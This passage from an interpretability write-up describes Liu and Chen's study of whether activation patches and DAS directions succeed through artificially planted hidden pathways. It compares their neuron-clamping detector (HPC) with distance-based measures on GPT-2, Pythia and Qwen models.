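In the last row, the pathway supplies 6 of the 8 points, so the decision is pathway-dominated. But the change doesn't count as a wrong-mechanism success, because it would have succeeded anyway.

The interventions included whole-state patches, mean differences at up to five times their normal size, and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen ran 1,500 interventions for each combination of task, patched site, pathway and random seed. They ran over 1.2 million on the three larger models alone.

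### Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges

Their own detector is called Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC). It doesn't use the labels. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts, and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.1% of values.
2. Carry out the intervention and note which answer the model gives.
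3. Run the intervention again, but move any later neuron that leaves its range for that answer back to the nearest end of the range. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
4. Measure how much of the margin disappears.

With LD for the logit difference, the score is

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / (median size of LD on natural prompts)

A score of 1 means that clamping removed as much margin as the model typically has on an ordinary prompt.

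In the small ReLU network from the previous section, moving the patched state closer to natural ones removed the effect of the mean difference on both B1 and B2, but clamping tells them apart. For B1, clamping sets hidden unit 3 back to zero, which removes the whole score of 0.5. For B2, unit 1 has the value 0.25, which also occurs in class A, so clamping changes nothing.

Clamping interferes slightly with normal runs. Each neuron leaves its range on 0.2% of the natural prompts for a given answer. A patch in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has 21,504 MLP neurons after it, so clamping would alter about 40 of them on an average prompt.

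### Distance from natural states

An alternative is to measure how far the patched state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried the distance to the nearest natural state and what they call the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural states. They also tried Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where natural states vary little.

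Each method is evaluated by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* describes the same measure for medical tests, as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one.

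The table shows average AUROCs on the gender task. Where there are two figures, they are the lowest and highest for the three visible families.

| Model | Local-PCA distance, visible | HPC, visible | Local-PCA distance, in-range | HPC, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
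| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.30 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The distance measures, including nearest-neighbour distance, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on this task, worse than guessing in every row. Wrong-mechanism successes were therefore usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. The same was true on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and Qwen, but in the Pythia models the distances scored close to chance. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring 0.60 to 0.82 in GPT-2 but about 0.3 on subject-verb agreement in Qwen.

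Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change tip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. In the example with lengths 1.5 and 3, a change succeeds without the pathway only if it is longer than 2, but with the pathway anything longer than 1.4 succeeds. Every wrong-mechanism success is therefore shorter than every genuine one. The result depends partly on Liu and Chen's deliberate choice to include changes of many sizes. This explanation would not apply if all the changes had the same length.

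Distance better indicates whether a pathway dominates a decision at all. When both failures and successes were labelled this way, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84. But distance measures also react to harmless changes. In a small artificial classifier, Liu and Chen set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful interventions. At those thresholds, the three distance measures also flagged 93 to 100% of changes that had no effect on later layers. HPC flagged none of them, because the later neurons stayed the same and there was nothing to clamp.

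Some interpretability tools use these distances. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, labels a patch "pernicious" if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2 and it changes the output by at least a tenth of the original difference. This rule would miss a wrong-mechanism success that stays close to natural states. It may also flag far too many patches, because the average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural activations equals their number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, a typical natural activation would have a distance of about 28, unless the software rescales the distance in a way its formula doesn't show.

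*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) argues that its interventions on Gemma 3 didn't cause general disruption, because the altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and nearly the same length. Liu and Chen's results show why this closeness can't rule out a wrong mechanism. Cosine similarity is also rather insensitive here, since natural activations from different trials mostly had similarities above 0.997. The paper also argues from the agreement of five different kinds of intervention, which is better evidence.

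### How well clamping works

On both tasks and all four models, HPC scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for successes through visible pathways. For silent pathways this result is close to circular, because clamping a new unit to its natural range, which is zero, is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. Liu and Chen regard all three visible families as a sanity check. When they clamped only neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts, the score was 0.51 to 0.77 on hijack and distributed pathways, which work through neurons that are often active.

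HPC was even better at identifying pathway-dominated decisions, scoring 0.95 or more for visible pathways. Part of the drop among successes may come from the score itself, which measures how much margin is lost and ignores whether the answer changes. In the earlier example, removing the pathway lowers the margin by six points for the change of length 3 but by only 1.5 points for the change of length 1.5. Ranking by lost margin therefore puts the genuine success above the wrong-mechanism one. Checking whether the clamped margin changes sign would have classified both correctly.

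The figures are also less stable than they appear from the averages. When Liu and Chen pooled all of GPT-2's gender configurations, HPC's scores for visible pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one configuration on a different graphics card changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and HPC's score from 0.86 to 0.76. Distances still did worse than HPC in both cases.

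In-range pathways are the harder test. Suppose two neurons each add their value to the margin, and on every natural prompt one is 1 and the other is 0, but which one varies by prompt. An intervention that sets both to 1 adds an extra point to the margin. Clamping doesn't remove that point, because each neuron is still within its natural range. On the gender task, HPC was close to chance for in-range pathways in GPT-2 and worse than chance in Qwen.

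To catch unusual combinations, Liu and Chen moved each later layer's activations to a surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural ones, then clamped them. This helped in some models. On the gender task, the score for in-range pathways rose from 0.70 to 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.60 to 0.74 in Pythia-6.9B, but it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. None of the detectors was reliably better than chance on the gender task in Qwen, and Liu and Chen describe in-range pathways as an open problem.

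### Searches that find the planted pathway

Liu and Chen also trained DAS directions on models that already contained a pathway. The table gives the share of successes in which a visible pathway supplied more than half of the margin.

| Model | Gender task | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
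| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS favors any direction that produces the predicted answer, and on the gender task the easiest such direction usually went through the planted pathway. Liu and Chen think this mostly didn't happen with GPT-2 on subject-verb agreement because the model's natural signal there is strong. In-range pathways accounted for far fewer of DAS's successes, 6 to 25% on the gender task.

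Liu and Chen also trained directions on the unmodified models, then applied them with the pathways present, at up to four times the normal strength. On the gender task, visible pathways still dominated 31 to 77% of the successes. A researcher who exaggerates a genuine direction can therefore trigger a hidden pathway without searching for one.

To test what happens when the genuine route is missing, Liu and Chen barred DAS from the 32 directions in which the patched state varies most, and from the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, the restricted search still succeeded on 12 to 26% of examples in GPT-2 with visible pathways, and all of those successes were pathway-dominated. In the Pythia models, 76 to 98% of successes were pathway-dominated. In Qwen, practically all were, although the search succeeded at all in only about a quarter of the configurations. On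 subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models, only 20 to 51% of successes were pathway-dominated. The genuine signal for that task probably extends beyond the 32 excluded directions, so barring a search from a few main directions doesn't guarantee removing all of the genuine signal.

### A penalty on unusual later activity

Grant and colleagues had tried to improve DAS by keeping the patched state close to natural states. Liu and Chen instead added a penalty for *later* MLP activations that lie far from those of natural runs with the predicted answer. They tested it on GPT-2 small, with the patch in layer 2 and the pathway in layer 4.

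| Gender task | Success without penalty | Pathway-dominated | Success with penalty | Pathway-dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 98.0% | 98.5% | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| Hijack | 94.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 4.7% |
| Distributed | 96.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 4.5% |
| Silent, restricted search | 52.5% | 100% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Hijack, restricted search | 66.0% | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Distributed, restricted search | 34.5% | 100% | 30.0% | 92.3% |

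In the unrestricted search, the penalty lowered success by 6 to 11 points and made nearly all the remaining successes come through the model's own mechanism. High accuracy without the penalty was therefore weak evidence of which mechanism the direction used, even though there was a genuine direction with nearly the same accuracy.

In the restricted search, the penalty made false successes less common, but almost all of the remaining ones still depended on the planted pathway. The penalty discourages use of that pathway, which helps only if a genuine one is available to the search. Liu and Chen advise against trusting restricted results even with the penalty.

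### How often unmodified models show the same signs

Planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how often real models contain similar pathways. Wu and colleagues had disputed the strength of the evidence that Makelov and colleagues' illusion occurs in real models. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the four models without planted pathways, adding indirect object identification as a third task in three of them. They counted the successful interventions that scored above 1.

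Standard interventions almost never reached that level. The share was at most 0.8% in every model and task, and usually zero, for whole-state patches, mean differences, DAS, and DAS mixed with random directions. This also shows that clamping rarely destroys a large part of a success for no good reason.

The restricted search gave a different result in one model. The table shows how many of its successes scored above 1 when the search excluded only the ordinary DAS direction and the main one or four directions of variation.

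| Model and task | Main directions excluded | Successes | Score above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object identification | 4 | 210 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9B, all three tasks | 1 | 2,232 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subject-verb agreement | 1 | 154 | 49 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, subject-verb agreement | 4 | 155 | 47 (30%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 1 | 71 | 10 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 4 | 69 | 8 (12%) |
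| Qwen2.5-7B, indirect object identification | 1 | 206 | 0 |

The cases in Qwen all came from patches at the last token in layer 20. In these cases, the patch pushed frequently active neurons outside their ranges, much as the hijack and distributed pathways do. Whole-state patches and mean differences at the same place produced no such cases. About half of the cases still scored above 1 when Liu and Chen used the version with the fitted surface.

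They call these cases candidates, because no one can switch off an unknown pathway to confirm it. The counts for one and four excluded directions come from the same sites and seeds, so they don't independently confirm each other. Unlike most of the planted wrong-mechanism successes, the candidates were far from natural states, so a distance measure might well have flagged them. Their local-PCA distance was 2.5 to 7 times that of whole-state patches.

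### What the low rate rules out

As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to known wrong-mechanism successes in the models with planted pathways. The threshold detected 80 to 94% of the successes that used a visible pathway, depending on the model and task, but at most 2.6% of those that used an in-range pathway.

For Pythia-6.9B, the catch rates on the two benchmark tasks were 90% and 94% for visible pathways, and 0% and 0.3% for in-range ones. If 1% of its 2,232 restricted successes had worked through something like a visible planted pathway, we would expect about 20 scores above 1, but there were none. If all of them had worked through in-range pathways, we would expect only 0 to 7 such scores. The absence of scores above 1 is therefore good evidence against visible pathways but almost no evidence against in-range ones.

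HPC can have a high AUROC and still miss most wrong-mechanism successes. For in-range pathways on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, its AUROC was 0.94, yet only 1.5% of the wrong-mechanism successes exceeded the threshold. HPC usually ranked them above the genuine successes, but clamping removed less than one typical margin. A real pathway that changes only close decisions could go undetected for the same reason, even if it pushed single neurons outside their ranges.

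The check also covers only the sizes of change that Liu and Chen tried. Relative to natural changes, these were much smaller than the steering vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues, so the low rate is no reassurance about steering with vectors that long.

### When later layers respond to the clamp

Liu and Chen warn that later layers may compensate for clamping, which could make a decision look more dependent on unusual activity than it is. Suppose an out-of-range neuron adds 3 to the margin, and a later neuron would add 2 if the first were switched off. Switching off the first neuron alone would lower the margin by 1. But if the later neuron can add its 2 only by leaving its own range, the clamp prevents this and the margin falls by 3. Some of the candidates in Qwen could have high scores for this reason.

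The severity of the problem depends on the type of compensation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition that already exists in the clean run, like the corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found. In indirect object identification, the seven heads that followed the paper's predicted pattern were all counterweights of this sort. When clamping weakens a signal, a counterweight only has to subtract less, which it can usually do without taking on unusual values. The error should therefore be smaller than with a backup that has to become unusually active.

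HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can't detect a pathway that runs through attention or other positions. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen analysed only every second MLP layer, which makes the check on the unmodified models less sensitive.

It would probably miss the original subspace illusion in GPT-2 too. The patch made an MLP write a signal it doesn't normally transmit, but the name movers then read that signal as they would in an ordinary run. Later neurons could all stay within their ranges because the unusual step happened at the patched component itself. Patching the whole MLP, as Makelov and colleagues did, reveals the problem.
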